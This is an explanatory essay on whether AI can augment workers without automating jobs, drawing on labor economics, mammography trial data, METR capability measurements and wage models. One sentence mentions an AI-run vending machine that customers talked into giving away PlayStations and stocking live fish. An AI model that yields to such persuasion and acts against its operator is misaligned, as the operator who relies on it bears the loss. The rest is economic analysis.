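# Can AI Augment Every Worker Without Automating Anyone's Job? Feasibility and the Choice of Whom to Augment

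## What does it mean to augment workers instead of automating their work?

Pro-worker AI is a proposal from labor economics for companies to build artificial intelligence that makes workers more capable instead of doing the work without them. Supporters favor it mainly because of its effect on income. Most people live on wages, and when a tool makes a nurse or an electrician more useful, some of the gain can reach that person as pay, whereas the gain from a machine that does the whole job goes first to the machine's owner. In the United States, income was shifting from workers to owners well before the current wave of AI. Workers' share of national income fell from 58 percent in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026).

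The main alternative to augmenting workers is to let automation proceed and compensate the people who lose out. Choosing between the two is harder because people mean different things by "augmenting" a worker.

### Tasks, jobs and workers

Economists in this field treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as stripping a cable or reading an X-ray. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) uses the example of radiologists, for whom O-NET, a US database of occupations, lists 27 tasks. These include reading mammograms, comforting worried patients and agreeing on care plans with other doctors. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most occupations, but could not do all of them in any occupation. Machine learning can do much more now than it could in 2018, but counting tasks is still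 useful because a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest to a person.

Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that a person did. Augmentation means that a tool makes a person better or faster at a task they still do, or able to do a new one. Both words describe changes to work, while displacement means that a worker loses a job, hours or tasks because of a technology, whether or not anyone meant it to replace people. Automation doesn't always eliminate jobs, since a bookkeeper whose software does the sums may spend the day on something else. Augmentation can eliminate jobs too, because a firm that gives its electricians faster tools may need only four of them where it used to need five.

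Pay also depends on expertise, which is know-how that a valuable task requires and that few people have. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs consist of preventing collisions. But almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

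### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types. Electrical work supplies their examples for four of the types, and medicine supplies the fifth.

- A labor-augmenting technology makes workers more effective at tasks they already do. An electrician swaps a hand-operated wire stripper for an electric cable stripper and finishes sooner.
- A capital-augmenting technology makes a machine better, cheaper or faster at what the machine already does. The same electrician buys a lighter, faster model of the electric stripper.
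- An automation technology moves a task from a person to a machine. A robot installs the cable, and the electrician does not.
- A new task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before. Ethernet networks, fiber optics, and heating and lighting that respond to whether anyone is in the room all brought new kinds of cabling into buildings, and somebody had to learn to plan, install and maintain it.
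- An expertise-leveling technology lets less expert workers do tasks once reserved for experts. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. Before that device, a phlebotomist had to draw blood, a laboratory technician had to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result.

The three economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They class new task-creating technologies as clearly pro-worker and automation technologies as clearly not. The other three types may or may not be pro-worker, because cheaper output can lower wages and leveling can bring new competition.

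The word "augment" is misleading here because, in its ordinary sense, it covers four of the five examples, while the economists endorse only one of them. The electric stripper, its better successor, the fiber-optic network and the oximeter all augment somebody. The capital-augmenting type is an even odder fit, since its definition would also include a faster cable-laying robot, which wouldn't make any electrician more capable.

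A task can be new to a worker but already familiar to others. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One lets junior mechanics attempt repairs that airlines normally leave to senior colleagues, and the other trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field that they assume has almost no incumbents. They call the spacecraft tool unequivocally pro-worker but concede that such cases may be rare. They also distinguish new kinds of work from more of the same work. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but they count most of these as more of the same because plenty of people already had the know-how or could pick it up quickly. Still, new work is substantial over longer periods, since more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

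The economist Joshua Gans sees a tension in the definition. Expertise commands a price because it is scarce, and a tool that expands what workers can do tends to make it less scarce. He points out that teaching is expertise-leveling too, and he cannot recall anyone saying that universal education was bad for workers. This objection is strong against tools like the oximeter, though Acemoglu and colleagues call those ambiguous and never call them harmful. It is weaker against fiber optics, which created both a skill and the demand for it. Gans also objects that nobody can be sure in advance which type a tool will turn out to be, and this is harder to answer. An AI aid for teachers might deepen what trained teachers do, or it might let many more people teach.

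### From Licklider to pro-worker AI

The hope of a partnership between people and computers predates this economic argument for it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the computer scientist Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He contrasted this with the large control systems of his day, where engineers had automated all they could and human operators filled the gaps. He wrote that these operators were "there more to help than to be helped".

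Licklider's evidence was a log of his own working hours from 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them. He wanted a machine to take that over. The founding text of augmentation therefore proposed automating most of this work, including the assistant's graph-plotting. Licklider was also ready to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he guessed that the partnership between people and computers might last 10, 15 or 500 years before then.

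Sixty years later, Brynjolfsson turned the contrast into an argument about power. His title, "The Turing Trap," refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers who try to imitate humans end up building substitutes for them, and that workers with good substitutes lose bargaining power over both wages and politics. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely. The trap is that the people living on those shares would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and could do little to resist if the owners changed their minds.

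Brynjolfsson also argues that extending what people can do is worth more than copying what they already do. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and a great deal of leisure, but no modern medicine or anything else that nobody had yet invented. He admits that augmentation and automation overlap, since "most technologies have elements of each", and that no official could reliably sort them beforehand.

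Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson published *Can we have pro-worker AI?* in 2023. MIT Sloan's account of the paper described a path of technology "to complement all workers". The economists' own summary on the policy site VoxEU was more guarded. They wrote that some automation by AI was inevitable and that the AI tools then being tested with programmers, writers and customer service agents "automate and augment human work simultaneously". The program writes a first draft, which is automation, and the worker applies judgment to it, which is augmentation. Their 2026 paper narrowed the goal to technologies that raise the value of expertise, and focused on new tasks.

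*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the contrast between augmentation and automation "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested", and asks why people contest the automation of office work after so often accepting it in factories. It also questions Brynjolfsson's example of Amazon. Brynjolfsson says that Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookstore when he could have put robot cashiers into existing ones, and he counts this as augmentation. The word fits reasonably well for a customer looking for an obscure book, but a clerk in a shop that lost its customers to Amazon might not call it augmentation.

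### Three claims inside one slogan

The charge of vagueness is fair when the idea shrinks to a slogan. "Augment everyone, automate no one" can mean any of these:

1. AI automates no task.
2. AI displaces no worker.
3. AI leaves no group of workers worse off.

The claim about tasks fails because nearly every useful tool takes over some task that a person used to do. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which Acemoglu and colleagues class as an automation technology. The writers resisted AI, including in a long strike in 2023, because it threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for. The same economists offer Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant as a real example of pro-worker AI. Engineers used to go through a factory's sensor data by hand, write up the repairs they recommended and translate the report into the client's language. The program now summarizes the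 data, drafts the recommendations and translates them, and the engineer corrects the result. This has reportedly halved the time it takes to write a report. If this counts as augmentation, and it seems perverse to deny that it does, then augmentation cannot require that people keep doing every task themselves.

The claim about displacement is harder to test and much closer to what people fear. It makes most sense as a claim about jobs and paid hours, because a version that also ruled out the loss of any single task would repeat the claim about tasks. The claim about groups adds pay and the value of skills. Either claim can be true without the other. Everyone in a trade might keep their job but earn less, or some might lose their jobs and move to better ones. The later sections test only these two claims.

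### One trial, several labels

In a large Swedish medical trial, whether AI augmented or automated the work depends on which part of the work one looks at. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to either that standard procedure or one with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. A radiologist always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back.

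Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings with AI, but the difference could easily be chance. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so the effect on either is unknown.

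Radiologists had far fewer readings to do with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard double-reading group, a reduction of 44 percent. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same reduction in the full trial.

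The program clearly augmented radiologists' work on the roughly 7 percent of scans with the top score, since two radiologists still read them and had the program's marks to help. For the 92 percent that went to a single reader, whether this was augmentation depends on the radiologist, because the first reader gained a new aid while the program's score replaced the second reader's work.

Reading mammograms is only one of the 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, so automating readings is different from automating the job. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Jessie Gommers as saying that the results do not support replacing professionals, that at least one radiologist still reads every scan, and that the time saved could go to other clinical work. Fredrik Strand of the Karolinska Institute, senior author of a separate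 Swedish study, told the trade site AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Both are probably right, since Strand was talking about replacing readings rather than the people who do them.

The researchers counted cancers and readings but did not record jobs or pay, so their results don't show whether anyone loses work, which depends on hospitals. They also did not time the radiologists, but Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, but breast radiologists are in short supply, which makes layoffs unlikely for now.

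AI may affect newcomers differently from their seniors. In the AI group, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, so beginners were left with the small share of scans that still got two readings. The rule affected only one of the trial's 16 radiologists, but a hospital that kept it permanently would need another way for trainees to practice.

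## Is AI more useful alongside people than in their place?

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist looked at every scan the program had scored, so the program did not have to be infallible. Economists who favor augmentation base their technical case on arrangements like this. They argue that AI makes too many mistakes to work alone but is already good enough to help someone who can catch them. That describes much of today's AI fairly well. But the mistakes are becoming rarer, and a firm can often do without most of the people who check for them long before the mistakes disappear.

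### The argument from imperfect AI

Acemoglu and colleagues think a tool has to work almost flawlessly, almost all the time, before it can replace a person. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers or a surgical robot that froze during a bypass. They also mention an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish after customers persuaded it to.

A tool that helps a person can be much less capable than one that replaces them and still be worth having. A doctor diagnoses better with a stethoscope than without one, and a builder frames a squarer house with a laser level than by eye. Neither tool has to be right about everything, since the user supplies the expertise.

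Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI can help with work that requires judgment. Older software follows rules written in advance, so it suits work that goes the same way every time. Most of the work that people still do varies from case to case, and there is no single best way to care for a cancer patient, remodel a kitchen or plan a lesson. AI learns from examples, which lets it give useful advice on such problems but also makes it less predictable than a conventional program. The economists conclude that AI will usually be worth more as a collaborator than as a replacement. They expect it to automate many tasks that need no judgment, dexterity or grasp of context, but they consider the core tasks of teachers, health-care workers and skilled tradespeople unsuited to full automation "at least at present".

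Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) express the point about judgment mathematically in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In their model, a worker improves a product design in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends when the worker fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort it takes, the process is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average.

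Suppose, for illustration, that design software raises M from 10 to 15. A worker who spots an improvement half the time has a γ/(1 − γ) of 1 and gains 5 from the software. A worker who spots one 80 percent of the time has a γ/(1 − γ) of 4 and gains 20. The software does the calculating and drawing for both, but it is worth four times as much to the worker who spots improvements more often.

Agrawal and colleagues call this skill opportunity judgment, and distinguish it from payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do once the facts are known, such as choosing a treatment after a diagnosis. Payoff judgment also usually becomes more valuable as tools improve, though not always, because people put in less effort when a tool is helping them. Someone must specify all this judgment beforehand to automate a process fully, so the three economists conclude that better tools may make full automation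 less likely.

The conclusion depends on what the tool can do. In the design example, Agrawal and colleagues assume that γ is the same with and without the software, so the software carries out improvements but never proposes any. That assumption is reasonable for a drafting program, but much less so for a language model, because a user can ask it what is wrong with the design.

The demand for near-perfection also seems too strict as a general rule. An employer deciding whether to automate a task will compare the tool with the person who does it now, who makes mistakes too. The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it later. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe driverless taxis spreading through American cities, and expect them to become safer than taxis with drivers. They also report that employment of professional translators in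 the United States has modestly declined as AI translation has improved. Plenty of customers evidently accept a translation with a few errors. The argument from imperfect AI is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, which is not true of a lot of office work.

### What two working tools show

The Electrician's Assistant drafts maintenance reports and also helps with repairs. An electrician facing a faulty machine can send it pictures of the hardware. The program matches them against a large database of past problems, most of which experienced electricians documented, and suggests what to try next. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker because, in their view, it gives people new tasks by letting them attempt harder repairs than they could manage before.

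The only measured effect they report is that engineers spend half as much time writing each report. They say no data exist to judge the tool's effect on wages. They expect demand for engineers and electricians to rise, and pay to rise with it, but concede that the tool could increase the number of people able to do the work and intensify competition between junior and senior technicians. Their account therefore leaves open whether an experienced electrician should welcome the tool.

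Their second example is More Like This, a search tool that the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services developed with the US patent office. Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications to find out whether an invention is new. With the older method, which matched exact terms such as an author's name or a year, an examiner might spend a day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. More Like This starts from a document the examiner has marked as relevant and suggests similar ones, even if they use different words. The examiner can also have it give more weight to the novel parts of an invention and less to standard industry terms. It returns results in seconds, compared with hours for the earlier search software.

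The patent office began adding AI search in 2021, and by June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the AI features. Acemoglu and colleagues say that examiners now find better references, but they don't report how much better, or whether the office grants fewer bad patents. Their verdict is a "tentative" yes. The tool makes examiners' expertise more valuable if they spend the saved hours on deeper comparisons that nobody had time for before, but it may just save labor if they only get through the same examinations faster.

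Both tools clearly help the people who use them, but neither example includes a trial of the AI working alone. The examples therefore can't show whether AI is more useful alongside an expert than in place of one.

### People alone, AI alone and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well people did with AI's help. People with AI did considerably better than people without it. But on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

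Two of the experiments show how both results can be true. In one, AI help raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55 percent to 69 percent, but the AI alone scored 73 percent. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with AI, while the AI alone scored 73 percent.

The pooled studies showed the same pattern. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This weakens the comparison with a stethoscope, which gives the doctor a sound to interpret. Most AI tools give an answer, and the user needs some skill to know when it is wrong.

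The losses came mainly in decision tasks, such as choosing between two diagnoses. Results looked more promising when people and AI created something together, such as a piece of text, but the evidence is thin because only about a tenth of the measurements concerned creative work. Nearly all of these experiments also used AI much weaker than today's. Better AI could improve or worsen these results, since it can help a person more but is also more likely to outperform that person.

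*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives a better idea than earlier work of how often AI outperforms people. It draws on thousands of evaluations in which workers scored AI's answers to tasks from the labor market. The answers were at least minimally sufficient in 60 percent of cases. They were as good as an average worker's and usable without editing in 49.7 percent, and better than an average worker's in 27 percent.

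These figures support Acemoglu and colleagues for now. An employer who used the answers unread would get output worse than an average worker's about half the time. Task length made surprisingly little difference. The study's fitted curve implies that AI matched the average worker on roughly 57 percent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and about 47 percent of those that take eight hours. The 27 percent is a problem for supporters of augmentation. If the pattern in the older experiments still holds, an average worker's corrections could do more harm than good on those tasks, although an expert's might not.

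The Swedish mammography trial was large, but it could not show how much the remaining radiologist added, because no group of women had their scans read by the program alone.

### How quickly the errors are becoming rarer

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the present balance between people and AI could last a long time and would be worth designing tools around.

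The best-known measurements of AI's progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best model's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly at skills used in AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

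The argument from imperfect AI depends on reliability, and a model that succeeds on half its attempts is far from flawless. METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which in the 2025 study was roughly a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, the difference was nearly fourteenfold, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50 percent and just over an hour at 80 percent.

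If both horizons keep doubling every 89 days, models will cross that gap quickly, completing 80 percent of tasks of a given length roughly seven to eleven months after they first complete half of them. One failure in five is still too many for a surgical robot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no 99 percent figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar because the 50 and 80 percent trends do. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the kind of reliability that Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind.

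Other researchers have checked the trend, and the speed of progress has held up better than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, while the recent progress is in the range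 where longer tasks really are harder.

It is more doubtful how well the measurements carry over to ordinary work. METR found that the models it tested did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that size would mean a model with a supposed horizon of a working week could reliably handle only an hour or so of real research work. This is good evidence against reading the METR chart as a forecast for whole jobs. It doesn't show that the real horizon has stopped growing, since Naam reports that OpenAI's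 still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

Both groups of economists rely on judgment, which is the hardest thing to test. METR has begun testing it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that people are still needed to decide what is worth doing. Yet METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Designing a useful test is close to what Agrawal and colleagues mean by opportunity judgment, so their assumption that this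 skill stays with people already looks less secure.

Some forecasters now expect the change very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would prefer, with no human researchers, to the world's best human research team working without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

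Acemoglu and colleagues' doubt about timing looks much less justified than it did in February, at least for software and AI research. It may stay justified for longer in work that METR does not test, such as rewiring a factory or calming a frightened patient. But a ten-year policy shouldn't assume that AI will keep making as many mistakes as it does now.

### When one weak task spoils the rest

Better AI can increase a worker's value for a while, rather than steadily reducing it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) explain why in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which the qualities of a job's tasks multiply. The name comes from the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the otherwise working space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which everything has to go right. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives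 everyday examples, including a cook who follows most of the recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of a job. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. The value of that improvement depends on how well the machine does its tasks.

In a simplified case that leaves out most of the paper's model, a job has four tasks and AI does each at quality q, where 1 is perfect. AI working alone produces q × q × q × q, or q⁴. A worker who concentrates on one task does it at quality 1, which makes the result q³. The worker therefore adds q³ − q⁴.

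| AI's quality on each task (q) | AI alone (q⁴) | AI with the worker (q³) | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.422 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When AI's quality, q, is 0.4, the worker does one task perfectly, but AI does the other three so poorly that most of the worker's effort is wasted. As AI improves, the worker's good work adds more to the result, and this contribution peaks when q is 0.75. After that, AI could do the fourth task well enough itself that the worker has less and less to improve, and when q is 1 the worker adds nothing.

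The peak comes later in jobs with more tasks. With n tasks it falls at (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for a job with ten tasks and 0.95 for a job with twenty. This gives some support to the idea that people in complicated jobs will stay valuable for longer, as long as their tasks depend on each other. This reasoning does not apply to a clerk who processes unrelated forms, because an error on one form does not spoil the next.

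Even in a model whose assumptions favor workers, a firm would fully automate the work well before AI became perfect, as soon as paying a person to fix the AI's remaining mistakes cost more than the fixes were worth. If a perfect day's output is worth $4,000, the worker in the four-task case adds about $420 a day when q is 0.75 and $290 when it is 0.9. Once q passes about 0.94, the worker adds less than $200 a day, so someone who costs that much is no longer worth hiring.

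Gans and Goldfarb are more hopeful about the period before that. They show that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks that still limit the result become more valuable. They therefore think that the usual measures of exposure, which add up how much of a job's work AI could do, overstate how many people will lose their jobs. In the simplified case, AI does three of the four tasks, so the job would be rated 75 percent exposed, but the worker who does the fourth task becomes more valuable as q rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

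In the same model, automating one task changes how profitable it is to automate the others, so a firm may automate nothing for a long time and then automate several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly. A worker could therefore see AI improve for years without any harm to their job and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### Why assisted tasks tend to merge into one automated run

Something similar can happen inside a job that AI is supposed to augment. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat a job as a sequence of tasks and ask which ones a firm will give to AI. They count a task as augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and as automated if AI's output goes into the next task unchecked.

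Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could help with the three middle tasks one at a time, with the data scientist checking the data, the analysis and the report. AI could also do all three in a single run, called a chain, and leave only the report to check. The report takes as long to check whether AI did one of the earlier tasks or both, so adding a task to the chain requires no extra checking, but it makes the whole chain somewhat more likely to fail.

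Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a report takes 20 minutes and AI gets both the analysis and the report right on 80 percent of its tries. If the data scientist sends back every failure for another attempt, checking takes 25 minutes on average. Finding the data by hand takes 5 minutes. If AI finds them as a separate task, with each check also taking 5 minutes and a 90 percent success rate, checking averages 5.6 minutes, so judged alone, finding the data should stay with the person.

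If AI also finds the data, as the first step in the chain, the whole chain succeeds 72 percent of the time, and the average time spent checking reports rises from 25 minutes to 27.8. The data scientist spends 2.8 more minutes checking but saves the 5 minutes of finding the data by hand, so the firm will give the task to AI even though the person was the better choice for it in isolation. With these numbers, the change saves time as long as AI finds the right data more than about 83 percent of the time.

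So AI that is far from flawless can automate a task in the middle of a chain, provided that someone catches its failures at the end. One person there may be enough. This is a serious gap in the argument from imperfect AI, which assumes that people will keep working beside a fallible tool at every task. The Electrician's Assistant may already work this way. If the engineer checks only the finished report, the program's summary of the sensor data counts as automated under Demirer and colleagues' definition.

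The weak point in their reasoning is the final check. A report based on the wrong year's sales figures can look sound, and a data scientist who no longer handles the data may be less likely to notice the mistake. Where errors stay hidden like this, a firm has good reason to keep people at the earlier checkpoints. Hospitals and airlines will presumably be slower than marketing departments to remove those checkpoints.

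Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in practice. They combined a list of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of which ones AI could do and with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They found that the tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in the workflow. AI is also more likely to do a similar task in occupations where it does the neighboring tasks. Among occupations with the same share of tasks that AI could do, it does less of the work where those tasks are scattered. These results fit the theory, but a language model supplied the order of the tasks in each occupation, so mistakes about the order could affect all three.

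If Demirer and colleagues are right, how a job's tasks are arranged matters as much as how many of them AI can do. Someone who prepares lectures does the background research, slides and examples in one block, which AI can take over in a single run. A tutor does similar tasks in short bursts between a student's questions, and handing over each burst separately is hardly worth the trouble. That protects the tutor from gradual automation but may not prevent a sudden one, since the researchers expect AI to enter tutoring as a complete automated tutor once it can do every part of the job well enough to link the parts together.

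## What happens to pay and jobs if AI automates nothing?

Even if AI never takes over a task, alone or in a chain, and only makes people better or faster at the tasks they already do, some of them could still lose their jobs. For example, faster tools might let four electricians do the work of five. Workers could also earn less, because the price of their work tends to fall when everyone in a trade works faster. Whether they gain or lose overall depends on how much more of that work customers then buy.

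### How many jobs a faster tool leaves

In a hypothetical trade, 100 electricians each wire 100 rooms a year, or 10,000 rooms in total. A new tool then lets each electrician wire 125 rooms a year, 25 percent more. If wages stay the same, labor is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass the savings on, a room costs 20 percent less, because it takes only 0.8 times as much labor (1 ÷ 1.25).

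If customers still want only 10,000 rooms, 80 electricians can do the work and 20 have to leave. Those 20 keep their jobs only if the lower price brings in enough new orders. Economists measure this response by the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is ε at every price, the number of rooms grows by a factor of 1.25^ε, and employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(ε − 1).

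| Demand elasticity | Rooms wired | Electricians employed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 80 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 11,180 | 89 | −11% |
| 1 | 12,500 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 15,625 | 125 | +25% |

The tool is the same in every row and automates nothing. It eliminates 11 jobs when the elasticity is 0.5 and creates 25 when it is 2.

An elasticity of 1 is enough to protect the jobs only because labor is the sole cost. If wages made up half the cost of wiring a room and cable the rest, the same tool would lower the price by only 10 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.1 to keep all 100 electricians in work. Most trades have costs besides labor, so an elasticity slightly above 1 would often not be enough.

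At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 11 percent less on wiring than before. They can spend that money on something else, which pays other people's wages, so the trade's loss isn't a loss to the whole economy. This does little to help an electrician who can't do the other work.

### From lost jobs to lower pay

The electricians could also keep all their jobs by accepting lower pay. They would have to sell 12,500 rooms instead of 10,000, which would take a 36 percent price cut at an elasticity of 0.5. Each would wire 25 percent more rooms at 64 percent of the old price and earn 20 percent less.

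*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) models pay in every trade at once. In the model, the economy produces its output by combining many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever group of workers, or machine, does it most cheaply. The number of people in each group stays fixed, and wages adjust until everyone has work.

The parameter λ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. When λ is below 1, tasks are complements, so extra wiring is of little use without extra plumbing and plastering. The three economists consider this the realistic case.

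In the simplest version, each group has tasks that nobody else can do and no machine can take over. With these task shares fixed, the change in a group's pay is

Δ ln w = (1/λ) × Δ ln y + (1 − 1/λ) × Δ ln A

where w is the group's wage, y is the output of the whole economy and A is the group's productivity. For small changes, a change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change.

The first term raises pay for every group, because a larger economy uses more of every task. The second is negative whenever λ is below 1, because when a group becomes more productive and supplies more of its tasks, their price falls by a larger percentage than the supply rises. If λ is 0.5, supplying 1 percent more of a task lowers its price by 2 percent, so the group earns 1 percent less unless the rest of the economy grows. For a small group, λ has the same effect as the demand elasticity had for the electricians.

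### What "everyone" has to mean

Suppose λ is 0.5 and there is no capital, so all income goes to workers. In the equation, a group's pay growth then equals twice the growth in total output minus the growth in the group's own productivity.

In the model, if every group becomes 10 percent more productive, total output also rises by 10 percent. Everyone's pay rises by 2 × 10 − 10, or 10 percent, which is the outcome supporters of augmentation hope for.

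If only one group becomes 10 percent more productive, and that group earns a tenth of all income, total output rises by 1 percent. The group's pay changes by 2 × 1 − 10, a fall of 8 percent, while everyone else's pay rises by 2 percent. (These figures are approximate. Solving the model exactly gives a fall of 7.4 percent and a rise of 1.8 percent.) Average pay rises by 1 percent, in line with output, but more than the whole gain goes to workers without the new tool.

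The same calculation works for larger groups:

| Share of income earned by the augmented workers | Change in their pay | Change in everyone else's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8% | +2% |
| 30% | −4% | +6% |
| 50% | 0 | +10% |
| 70% | +4% | +14% |
| 100% | +10% | n/a |

The augmented workers gain only if they together earn more than half of all income. For other values of λ below 1, the threshold is 1 − λ, or a fifth when λ is 0.8. In every row where some workers are left out, those workers do ten percentage points better than the augmented ones, so an electrician in this economy would be better off if plumbers got a better tool than if electricians did.

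Individual electricians would still want the tool. One person's extra work is too little to lower the price of wiring, so the first electrician to get it earns about 10 percent more. Pay falls once the whole trade has it. Workers may therefore welcome a tool, and truthfully say so in surveys, even if it later lowers pay across their occupation.

Some groups can also lose pay even if AI helps every group. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that AI makes the average worker 5 percent more productive but programmers, a small group, 15 percent more productive. Programmers' pay then falls by 5 percent (2 × 5 − 15 = −5), while pay rises by 8 percent for a group whose productivity rises by only 2 percent. At this value of λ, a group loses pay if its productivity grows more than twice as fast as the average. Augmenting everyone raises everyone's pay in this model only if the gains are fairly even, and AI currently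 helps programmers much more than roofers.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo likewise warn against presuming that augmented workers earn more.

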